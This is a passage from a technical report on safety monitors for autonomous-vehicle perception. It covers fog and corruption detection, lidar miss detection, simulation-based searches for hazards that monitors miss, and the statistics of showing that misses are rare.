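Detection improved gradually as the corruption got stronger, but was still far from perfect at the highest level. If the scores followed the bell curves above, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 would miss about two thirds of corrupted images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. CovariateFlow also needs an extra backward pass through its network for every image, which slows it down. The images are much smaller than those from a car's camera, so the figures may not apply to them.

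Other scores react to blur and noise in the opposite way. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) applied seven common detectors to networks with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned what normal images look like, so the detectors should have performed at chance, but they rated blurred images as abnormal and noisy ones as normal. Engineers therefore need to test each kind of sensor fault separately.

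### How general is the drop?

The evidence shows fairly consistently that small changes are harder to detect. In the fog tests by Keser and colleagues, all 16 published combinations of image network and density estimate missed more images in light fog than in dense fog, with differences of 8 to 62 percentage points. The differences were smallest for DINOv2, another foundation model, which missed many images even in dense fog.

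How sharp the drop looks also depends on the measure. In the bell-curve example, reducing the shift from four standard deviations to two lowers the AUROC by 0.08 but raises the miss rate, at a 5% false alarm rate, from 1% to 36%. This may partly explain why the AUROC figures Viviers and colleagues report change gradually while the miss rates in fog change abruptly.

Some monitors show no drop in detection from strong to weak changes because they detect neither well. One of the simplest models that Viviers and colleagues tested was no better than chance on the smaller images, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50 at every strength. A sharp drop is common among monitors that detect strong changes well, but its size in real traffic is uncertain because all of these comparisons use simulated or artificially edited images. The real fog photographs form a single group, so they do not show how the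 miss rate changes as fog thickens.

### Should a foggy image count as normal?

An alarm in light fog is correct only if light fog counts as abnormal, and researchers disagree about whether it should. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that a known object should count as normal even if it looks different, because the purpose of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training images. In their full-spectrum tests, a monitor must flag new kinds of objects and accept known ones in a new style. For example, a system trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source should also accept chest X-rays from other hospitals.

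Their own score tries to cancel out the style of an image:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here p(x) is the density of the network's final features, and p(xₙ) is the density of simple statistics from its first layer, which mainly reflect style. CovariateFlow is designed for the opposite purpose, to detect changes in fine detail given the image's coarse content.

*OpenOOD v1.5* tested a large set of detectors with the full-spectrum label, which treats shifted images as normal, and the AUROC of most fell by more than 10%. The AUROC of a detector that uses only the classifier's highest class probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61. *OpenOOD v1.5* gives two reasons for labelling images this way. A person would not call a blurry dog an unknown object, and a system that refuses to classify shifted images loses the benefit of a network that can classify them correctly.

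Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give an example of such a needless alarm. They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. A detector called ViM had rated the original photograph as more normal than 99% of images of new objects, but it rated the zoomed version as more normal than only 62% of them.

By contrast, Viviers and colleagues point out that a changed image can be the first sign of a failing sensor and that networks often fail silently under such changes. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) also argue that monitors should detect changes in style and corruption as well as new classes, because both can lead to unpredictable results. They therefore extend the evaluation of OpenOOD's detectors to changes in style and corruption.

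The results of *OpenOOD v1.5* also support this side. Its ImageNet classifier was right on 76% of the original images, but only 54% of those in the full-spectrum test, which includes shifted images. The classifier therefore gets many of the images that count as normal in this test wrong.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky mixed sketches of known objects with photographs of new ones and tested detectors under two definitions of an abnormal input. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.46 when only new objects counted as abnormal, and 0.77 when every wrong classification did. Under the second definition, it did better than eight more elaborate detectors in all five comparisons. One of those detectors, Max-Logit, was slightly better at finding new objects in one comparison, but only because it scored misclassified known objects as more normal, when a safety monitor should score them as less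 normal.

For the car, the full-spectrum label is appropriate only in conditions where engineers have shown that the 2-metre bound holds. In other conditions, there is a case for raising an alarm as a precaution. The monitor should also warn about a dirty lens before it causes errors, because someone can clean it, but alerting the operator may be enough without making the car brake.

### Missing laser returns and missed objects

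Lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, can suffer dropouts, in which some pulses produce no usable return, perhaps because of dirt or spray. Counting the returns would reveal that a sensor has lost a quarter of its beams. But a distant pedestrian may reflect only a few pulses, and losing those would hardly change a total of tens of thousands.

When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no detection whose confidence a monitor could check. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) addresses such misses in the lidar detector CenterPoint. It counts a frame as an error if the detector misses any road user in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. CenterPoint made such errors in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

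TRIM summarises each channel of the detector's internal activations with five statistics, including the mean and the maximum. A small network then processes these summaries over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds, because objects often disappear gradually as something blocks the view or returns become sparse. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 82% to 76%.

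| Errors detected | False-alarm rate | Share of all frames with an alarm | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 18% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and frame counts. At 95% recall, TRIM raises an alarm on 79% of frames, and 18% of those alarms are correct, barely more than the 15% expected from random alarms. The detector's own confidence does worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects and therefore more confident detections.

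Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM as a low-compute addition to other evidence, not as an alarm on its own. They tested one detector on one dataset and did not report results for different weather or for lidar dropout, so the study does not show how fog or a damaged sensor affects TRIM's performance.

### Mapping the weather in which a detector still works

Engineers can also measure in advance how much bad weather a detector tolerates. Li, Cao and colleagues did this with a method called ALONSO. They added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to 7,481 street photographs, in 4,201 combinations of up to three factors. They then tested three vehicle detectors on the edited images and required an F1 score of at least 0.65.

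| Detector | F1, clear weather | F1, half-strength fog and strongest darkness | Combinations that meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 (72%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 (12%) |

The best detector in clear weather was the only one that failed in the combination of fog and darkness shown here. The three detectors disagreed in 63% of all combinations. A monitor that uses only the image would raise the same alarms for all three, so it cannot be right for all of them when they disagree. When Li, Cao and colleagues used one detector's map to make predictions for another, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own map.

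Three factors with nine levels each give 729 settings, which would take a long time to test. ALONSO starts by testing 11 of them and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates F1 at untested settings and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tests the setting that should most reduce the uncertainty about which others pass, and repeats this until the share of undecided settings has stayed at or below 10% for three updates in a row.

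On average, ALONSO stopped after 69 tests. In 188 of 190 runs, its map wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, only 6 and 13 settings failed the requirement, so the one failing setting that the map missed in each run was more than 5% of the total.

Predicting the map for an individual new image is much harder. Given a clear photograph from a route with earlier measurements, ALONSO correctly predicted 78% of the results. Four tests on the new image raised this to 82%, but ALONSO still passed 16% of the failing conditions and rejected 27% of the acceptable ones.

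The requirement is also weak for a safety argument, because a detector can reach an F1 score of 0.65 while missing 35% of vehicles if no more than 35% of its detections are false. The test did not include pedestrians. All the weather was artificial, and Li, Cao and colleagues leave open whether the maps hold for natural weather on new routes.

To use such a map on the road, a monitor would also need an estimate of the current weather. With fog, darkness and rain all at one third of full strength, YOLO11s still met the requirement, but the nearest estimated failure was only 0.16 away, with each condition measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weather estimate were off by more than that, the monitor could treat the detector as reliable in conditions where it fails.

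## How can simulation find the hazards that a monitor misses?

Li, Cao and colleagues based their weather maps on separate photographs, so the maps show where a detector fails, but not whether the car then hits someone or whether the monitor warns in time. A driving simulator can show both, but nobody can simulate every situation. The highway scenario in *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) has 20 adjustable parameters, such as the speeds and positions of other cars. With only two values for each, there would be more than a million combinations, which would take about a year to run at 30 seconds each. Engineers therefore use search algorithms to pick the runs most likely to expose a missed hazard.

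### Turning a missed hazard into a number

Falsification searches the parameters of a scenario for a counterexample, which is a run that violates a written requirement. For a monitor, a run violates the requirement if harm occurs and no alarm came at least d seconds before, where d is 1.5 seconds for the car in the earlier examples. The monitor computes its scores during the search but is disconnected from the brakes, because a timely alarm would otherwise prevent the harm.

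A yes-or-no result gives no indication of how close a run came to violating the requirement. Many searches therefore use robustness, a number that is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails. For the car it could be

J(x) = max( m(x) / 10, a(x) − θ )

Here x is the set of scenario parameters and m is the stopping margin, the distance in metres between the stopped car and the pedestrian. If the car hits her, m is negative and gives the extra distance the car would have needed to stop. The variable a is the highest monitor score up to 1.5 seconds before the impact (or before the closest approach, if there is no impact), and θ is the alarm threshold, here 0.8. Dividing by 10 puts metres on roughly the same scale as scores. J is negative only if the car hits the pedestrian and the monitor gave no timely alarm.

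One search loop then has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The algorithm picks a fog intensity from 0 to 1, a height of the sun from 0 to 60 degrees, and the moment when the pedestrian steps out, from 2 to 6 seconds before the car would reach her. With less than 2 seconds, even perfect perception might not prevent the crash.
2. **Simulate.** The car drives the scene.
3. **Score.** The algorithm computes J.
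4. **Update.** It uses the results so far to pick new parameters that should lower J.
5. **Stop.** The search ends when it has used up its budget. Stopping at the first counterexample would leave other kinds of missed hazard undiscovered.

These are four runs from such a search, with invented numbers:

| Run | Fog | Sun | Pedestrian steps out | Stopping margin | Highest timely score | J | Result |
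|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50° | 4.0 s ahead | 2.8 m | 0.30 | 0.28 | No crash |
| 2 | 0.9 | 30° | 3.0 s ahead | −6.0 m | 0.95 | 0.15 | Crash, timely alarm |
| 3 | 0.5 | 30° | 3.0 s ahead | −3.0 m | 0.86 | 0.06 | Crash, timely alarm |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10° | 2.5 s ahead | −1.5 m | 0.72 | −0.08 | Missed hazard |

In run 1, the stopping margin determines J, so the search moves towards more dangerous conditions. In runs 2 and 3, the alarm score determines J, so the search moves towards conditions that produce a lower alarm score. A search that minimised only the stopping margin would have continued from run 2 into thicker fog, where the crashes are worse but the monitor catches them all.

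### Crashes that the monitor already catches

Cheng and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in practice. Their monitor reads signals from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and predicts whether a collision will follow within three seconds. They trained it on randomly chosen simulations, then compared three ways of choosing the same amount of extra simulation for retraining. The first was uniform random sampling. The second was the crash-seeking search from *AV-FUZZER* by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), which uses a genetic algorithm to vary other vehicles' manoeuvres until the car gets into danger. The third was their own search for scenarios that the monitor predicts wrongly.

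The table shows what share of the frames before a collision the monitor flagged, using a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames. The "missed before" columns cover only collisions that the original monitor missed at a stricter threshold.

| Extra simulations | Highway, all | Highway, missed before | Junction, all | Junction, missed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 25.3% | 76.3% | 35.0% |
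| Uniform sampling | 51.2% | 28.5% | 74.5% | 41.1% |
| Search for crashes | 47.0% | 31.1% | 76.8% | 44.2% |
| Search for monitor errors | 53.9% | 39.8% | 77.6% | 47.4% |

On the full highway test, the crashes from the crash-seeking search did not improve recall. But they helped with previously missed collisions more than random simulations did, so some of them must have been informative. The search for monitor errors gave the highest recall in all four columns.

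The size of its advantage is uncertain. On the highway, the original monitor's recall had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points across training runs, which is larger than the 6.9-point gain. Judging from the published detection rates, each "missed before" column is also based on only about 16 collisions. Cheng and colleagues chose these collisions because the original monitor missed them, so almost any retrained monitor would probably do better on them. The fair comparison is therefore between the three kinds of extra simulation.

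Their search also uses a different objective from J. Their objective averages the absolute difference between the monitor's score and the correct label (0 or 1) over all frames in a run. In a 30-second run that ends in a crash, only the last three seconds have the label 1, so a monitor that stays at zero throughout has an average error of 0.1. A monitor that wrongly gives a score of 1 during half of a safe run has an average error of 0.5. This objective therefore favours long false alarms over missed crashes. Engineers who mainly want to find misses would do better with an objective like J.

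### Random sampling and Bayesian optimisation

Random sampling can be enough if failures are common. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, using an earlier version of TaxiNet, Boeing's network for following the centre line. They used Scenic, a programming language for scenes, to specify ranges and probabilities for the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position. VerifAI, a testing toolkit, drew scenes from the Scenic program, ran them in a flight simulator and computed the robustness of each run. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in 10 seconds and stay there.

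The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, all the failures they retested disappeared, so perception had caused them. The study had no runtime monitor, but engineers could use the same tools to search for hazards that a monitor misses, since *VERIFAI* (2019) accepts requirements written as temporal logic formulas, objective functions or program code.

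*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) explains that VerifAI also has samplers that learn from earlier runs. One uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts J for untested parameters and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The sampler then picks a run where J is likely to be low or is still very uncertain. This suits slow simulations with few parameters. The ALONSO weather maps from the previous section relied on a similar model.

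### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, selects those with the best scores, and combines or slightly changes them to make the next generation. It works well for discrete choices such as the type and order of image faults. In *SiMOOD*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023) use it to find image faults that make a simulated emergency braking system fail. They define 175 faults in 15 categories, such as smoke or condensation on the lens. Testing all of the roughly 30,000 ordered pairs of faults would take three weeks at a minute each. According to *SiMOOD*, the search finds a set of hazards at least ten times faster.

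Some hazards appeared only when faults occurred together. The detector recognised a pedestrian under either of two faults alone, but could miss her under both, even when each was weaker. Testing one fault at a time would not have found these hazards. The study used a single object detector and variations of one fixed scene, and it did not limit its search to hazards that a monitor would miss.

Another approach is to search over the perception errors directly. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) look for the hazard envelope of a learned component, meaning the combinations of scenario and component behaviour that lead to a safety violation. For the car, overestimating a pedestrian's distance by 5 metres is dangerous when she is 25 metres ahead but harmless at 60 metres.

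The method, MLCSHE, evolves one population of scenarios and another of perception error sequences. It scores each scenario by simulating it with several error sequences, and each error sequence by simulating it with several scenarios. Because the same pair can end differently in repeated simulations, MLCSHE places the boundary of the envelope where the probability of harm reaches a chosen level. In tests on a driving system in CARLA, it found significantly more distinct parts of the boundary than a standard genetic algorithm or random search did, and it found them faster.

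Engineers can use the envelope to decide which errors a monitor has to catch. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) describes monitors that forecast a safety measure, such as the distance from the centre line, a few seconds ahead.

### Adaptive stress testing

A counterexample matters more if it could easily happen on the road, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. At each time step, a learning algorithm picks a disturbance, such as an error in a measured position. It receives a higher reward for more likely disturbances and a large penalty if no failure occurs. A failure that needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times more likely than one that needs five independent disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each. To find missed hazards, engineers would apply the penalty unless J is negative.

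Researchers first used adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars and used deep reinforcement learning to find failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied it to lidar perception by adding simulated rain, snow and fog to recorded drives. They found likely failures in tracking and predicting other road users, using smaller disturbances than the other methods they tested.

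The most likely failure may not be a useful one. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find crashes no driver could have avoided, and often the same type repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, which led to more varied failures. In the example search, the 2-second minimum for the pedestrian serves a similar purpose. Which failure counts as most likely also depends on the probabilities the engineers assign to each disturbance, and they may not know how often a real sensor makes such errors.

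### Generated outliers

The last method needs no driving simulator. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) train an image generator on outliers, then search the generator's inputs for pictures that a detector classifies as normal. The detectors had to accept small photographs of animals and vehicles and reject pictures of house numbers. Six detectors had AUROCs above 0.99 on the ordinary house numbers, but only 0.17 to 0.89 on the generated ones.

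The ordinary test therefore showed almost nothing about which of the six detectors were more robust. But the low figures come from images chosen to fool each detector, so they do not predict its performance on typical outliers.

### Starting from near misses

The methods so far mostly vary a whole drive from its beginning. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (December 2025), Naziri, Stocco and colleagues start instead from moments when a simulated car almost crashed. Their tool, Foresee, finds up to four such moments in a drive without failures, using the recorded positions and speeds. It then simulates four variations of the few seconds around each moment, for example with a different type of vehicle or a different steering angle for the nearest road user.

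With ten-second clips and two driving systems, about 1,800 short simulations produced an average of 122 collisions when Foresee chose the moments to simulate. The average was 53 when the moments were chosen at random, and 88 when they were chosen by the scores of SelfOracle, the image monitor from the section on alarm sequences. SelfOracle used only camera images, while Foresee used exact positions from the simulator.

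For one of the driving systems, Naziri and colleagues also tested clips around every second of every drive, which took 43 days of computing for three repetitions. That search found 233 collisions, compared with 94 for Foresee. A focused search can therefore miss more than half of the failures that a fuller search would find, so finding no counterexamples does not prove that a monitor is safe. Engineers looking for missed hazards could start from near misses during which the monitor raised no alarm.

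### Why counterexamples do not give a miss rate

Suppose a search of 500 runs finds 60 missed hazards, 55 in light fog with low sun and 5 in clear weather. The monitor's miss rate is not 60 / 500 = 12%, because the search deliberately returned to conditions where it had already found misses. The counts also don't show which condition leads to more misses in service. Suppose light fog with low sun occurs in 1 drive out of 1,000 and clear weather in 700, and hazards are equally common in both. If the monitor misses 50% of hazards in the fog and 2% in clear weather, 28 times as many misses occur in clear weather. Engineers can correct for the search with importance sampling, which weights each run by how often its conditions occur in service.

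Random runs have the same problem if the sampling ranges are unrealistic. Fremont and colleagues started the aircraft up to 8 metres off the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course, so their 44.8% failure rate does not apply to normal taxiing.

Counterexamples are more useful for finding causes. Fremont and colleagues plotted robustness against each parameter and found that TaxiNet failed in the early morning, at the intersection with another runway, and on some clear afternoons. They suspected the aircraft's shadow caused the afternoon failures, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. With more parameters or generated images, engineers can group failures by similarity. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) recommends inspecting a few images from each group, for example five, and working out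 the correct answer for each by hand.

Engineers can then retrain the monitor on new scenarios from each group, but they need other scenarios to test it. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) starts from the premise that nobody uses the benchmark data to build or validate the monitor. Splitting the counterexamples at random would not keep the training and test data separate, because a search produces many near-copies and some would end up in both sets. It is safer to hold back whole groups or a whole simulated town for testing, and to run a new search against the retrained monitor, which may have new weaknesses.

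Counterexamples are also unsuitable for calibrating a conformal threshold. The search selected them for their low scores, so they are not exchangeable with ordinary hazards. A threshold low enough to catch them would probably cause far more false alarms than are needed to achieve the chosen miss rate.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search algorithm will exploit anything that lowers J, including faults in the simulator. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) report that seven of the 23 objects they wanted to place beside a road in CARLA passed every check before the run and then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road. In one of their scenarios, oncoming cars appeared so close together that they hit each other before the tested car arrived. Naziri and colleagues had to place vehicles slightly above the road to keep them from colliding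 with invisible objects on it. Engineers therefore need to watch a recording of each counterexample before they change the monitor.

Simulated weather can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. Fremont and colleagues noticed that their flight simulator seemed to draw rain only at settings of about 25% or more. A search below that level would make light rain look harmless, when in fact the images contained no rain. Rain that does appear can still differ from real rain. The monitor in the previous section, for example, detected synthetic rain far better than real rain.

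The same scenario can also end differently when it is repeated. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision and diverged afterwards. This divergence matters less for missed hazards, because a timely alarm has to come before the collision, but other simulations contain randomness from the start. Suppose a search tries 1,000 scenarios that each have a 2% chance of a missed hazard. It will record about 20 counterexamples, and if engineers rerun each of them once, they will probably reproduce none. Rerunning each counterexample many times separates reliable failures from rare ones.

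Another check is to use a second simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose simulators and reported a failure only if both agreed. They compared the results with a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a specific vehicle, here a 1:16-scale electric car. The two simulators together predicted the twin's failures better than either did alone. They also cite an earlier study in which two commercial simulators gave inconsistent results on the same pedestrian-detection tests.

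A counterexample is more credible when the simulators agree on it, but it may still be real when they disagree, because only one of them may show low sun or fog realistically. The comparison also extended only to the digital twin, so it does not show how often the simulators predict failures of the physical car. To check a missed hazard, engineers can recreate the scene on a test track with a dummy pedestrian and compare the monitor's scores with those from simulation.

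### Closed-loop test sets in 2026

Fixed test sets complement a search because they let engineers compare systems on the same scenarios. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built *Fail2Drive* from 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair contains a familiar situation, and the other changes a single aspect of it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changed routes cover 17 new types of scenario, and models may not be trained on them. The success rates of seven driving models were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The scores of the four best models, including one with lidar, fell from almost perfect to zero.

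Gerstenecker and colleagues tested driving models without separate monitors and do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. The pairs would still suit a monitor test. Some changes, such as a traffic cone in the next lane, should not affect driving, so stopping for them would count as a false alarm, and failing to stop for the wall would count as a miss.

Bulat and colleagues vary one measured factor in small steps to find where behaviour changes, and call the result a failure-boundary profile. In one scenario, two parked cars leave a gap that shrinks from 3.64 metres to nothing over 12 steps. For each width, they estimate how often a driving model attempts to pass and how often it passes without contact. By these estimates, a model called TFv6 attempts the gap half the time at 2.82 metres and passes without contact half the time at 2.84 metres, so it largely stops trying when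 it can no longer fit. Two other models drove on even when the gap was closed. One of them, SimLingo, had the highest average driving score on the blocked widths (52.2) because the score rewards progress, while the models that always stopped at those widths scored about 40. With only three runs per width, the boundaries are approximate, and the 2.82-metre figure could be anywhere from 2.59 to 3.06 metres.

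To build a similar profile for a monitor, testers would vary the fog intensity and plot how often the car crashes with the monitor disconnected and how often the monitor gives a timely alarm. Suppose the car crashes in half of the runs at an intensity of 0.35, but the monitor gives timely alarms in half of them only at 0.5. Most of the missed hazards would then lie in or near the range from 0.35 to 0.5, and repeating the same runs after retraining would show whether that range had narrowed.

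## How much data is needed to show that misses are rare?

A search for counterexamples can show that a monitor misses hazards, but it can't show how rarely this happens because its scenarios are too selective. To claim that a monitor misses at most 1% of hazards, engineers need to test it on about 300 hazards that resemble those in service, even if it detects every one.

### If the monitor detects every hazard

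Suppose the monitor misses a share m of hazards, and each hazard is an independent trial. The probability that it detects n hazards in a row is then (1 − m)ⁿ. The engineers want a test that a monitor with a miss rate above 1% would pass less than 5% of the time, so they need

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The monitor therefore has to detect 299 hazards out of 299. If the car meets one hazard every 10,000 km, this takes about 3 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 30 km/h would need six weeks. If one hazard in ten occurs in rain, collecting enough data to make the same claim for rain alone would take the same cars more than a year.

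Passing this test gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. This result applies to one monitor with a fixed threshold, whereas the conformal miss bounds hold on average over calibration sets. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is at most 1%, because that probability also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

Good monitors often fail the test. One that misses 0.5% of hazards, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299. To have a 95% chance of passing, a monitor must miss no more than about one hazard in 5,800.

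After n hazards without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a limit of 10% after 30 hazards, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to whole vehicles. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. Supporting a claim about a monitor's miss rate takes less driving because hazards are far more common than deaths.

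### If it misses a few

When the monitor misses k of n hazards, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson method. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate m at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hazards out of n. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the one above.

| Misses | Hazards needed to claim at most 1% | Distance at one hazard per 10,000 km |
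|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.0 million km |
| 1 | 473 | 4.7 million km |
| 2 | 628 | 6.3 million km |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10.5 million km |

The engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 299 hazards and extend the test to 473 after a single miss, a monitor with a miss rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. The upper end comes from the same equation with 0.025 on the right, and the lower end is the miss rate at which k or more misses has a probability of 2.5%. The monitor in the earlier table of raw counts missed 12 of 40 hazards, or 30%, so its interval runs from about 17% to 47%.

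### Frames are not independent trials

A hundred episodes of 100 frames each contain 10,000 frames, but they don't provide 10,000 independent trials. Let b be the number of frames per episode and ρ the correlation between the monitor's results on any two frames of the same episode. The average of b such results varies 1 + (b − 1)ρ times as much as the average of b independent ones. The effective sample size of N frames is therefore

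N / [1 + (b − 1)ρ] = 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 198

If the monitor misses 10% of these frames, an evaluator who treats them as independent would report a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 4.2 points.

More frames from the same episodes barely help. Using a camera with ten times the frame rate would raise the effective sample size from 198 to 199.8, even if ρ stayed the same, while recording another 100 episodes would double it. For the zero-miss test, counting each hazard once is safer, because a test without misses can't show how strongly misses cluster.

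Separate hazards can also be related, for example if they occur on one route or during one storm. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with one extra unknown, the probability that the next run fails if the last one did. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when an assessor has some doubt that a safety monitor's decisions are independent, the confidence justified by a growing number of error-free decisions first rises and then falls towards zero. A very long run without errors can mean that conditions stayed easy. For instance, a monitor that fails only in low sun could have a perfect record after weeks of cloud.

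### When perception and monitor fail together

Multiplying perception's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the rate of undetected failures. If perception fails on 1% of drives and the monitor misses 1% of failures, an undetected failure should occur on one drive in 10,000. Testing the two components separately to demonstrate each 1% takes far fewer drives than demonstrating 1 in 10,000 directly, but the product is correct only if the monitor's miss rate applies to the failures that this perception network actually produces.

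Suppose 10% of drives take place in low sun, which is hard for both components.

| | Low sun | Other drives | Average over all drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drives | 10% | 90% | |
| Perception fails | 10% | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| Monitor misses a failure | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Undetected failure | 4% | 0.002% | 0.40% |

The engineers measure the 5.8% miss rate by inserting artificial perception errors into a representative set of drives. Multiplying it by the average failure rate of 1.09% gives 0.063%, or about 6 undetected failures in 10,000 drives. The true number is 40, because most real failures happen in low sun, where the monitor misses more of them. Overall, it misses 37% of real failures.

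Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same effect when separate teams write programs for the same task. Using several such programs together improves reliability, but by much less than it would if they failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every program.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, extend this reasoning to checkers, components that look for errors in another component's output. A checker's coverage is the share of failures that it detects, so it equals one minus the miss rate. In terms of miss rates, their result is:

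P(undetected failure) = average failure rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss failures on the inputs where they are most common. In the example, it is 0.34%, more than five times the product. It is negative if the checker works best where the other component is worst. The product is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit.

Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage is meaningful only for a particular main component, or a range of possible ones, to be checked. In principle, changing that component or how people use the system can move coverage to any value from 0 to 1.

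This affects tests with artificial faults. Popov and Strigini accept such tests for computer errors caused by cosmic rays, because stronger radiation of the same kind should produce the same mix of faults, only more often. Nobody has a similar reason to expect inserted software faults to resemble real ones. Likewise, if engineers create a perception error by shifting an estimate 5 metres, it may be easier to detect than an error caused by low sun.

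### A safer controller with a less useful monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage changes as the driving network learns. They trained a network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions of it during training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used lidar and conventional software, and braked if the car was about to hit something.

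Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded commands and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. Coverage here means the share of crashes the monitor prevented.

| Traffic and version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
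| Normal, version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles, version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles, version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the denser traffic, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. Version 5 had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

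With the monitor, version 5 crashed 0.174 times per km, averaged over four levels of traffic. An engineer who assumed coverage had stayed the same since version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

Training did not always have this effect. In normal traffic with the monitor, the first version crashed 0.228 times per km, so the final version was still much safer. The cars were far worse than any real product, and the replay method let the monitor prevent crashes but not cause them. Terrosi and colleagues present the results only as proof that the problem can occur, and they recommend assessing the controller and monitor together after every change.

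### Making rare misses common in simulation

Testing the whole system together again requires a lot of data, because undetected failures are rare. In a simulator, engineers can make these failures more frequent and then correct the results for the increase.

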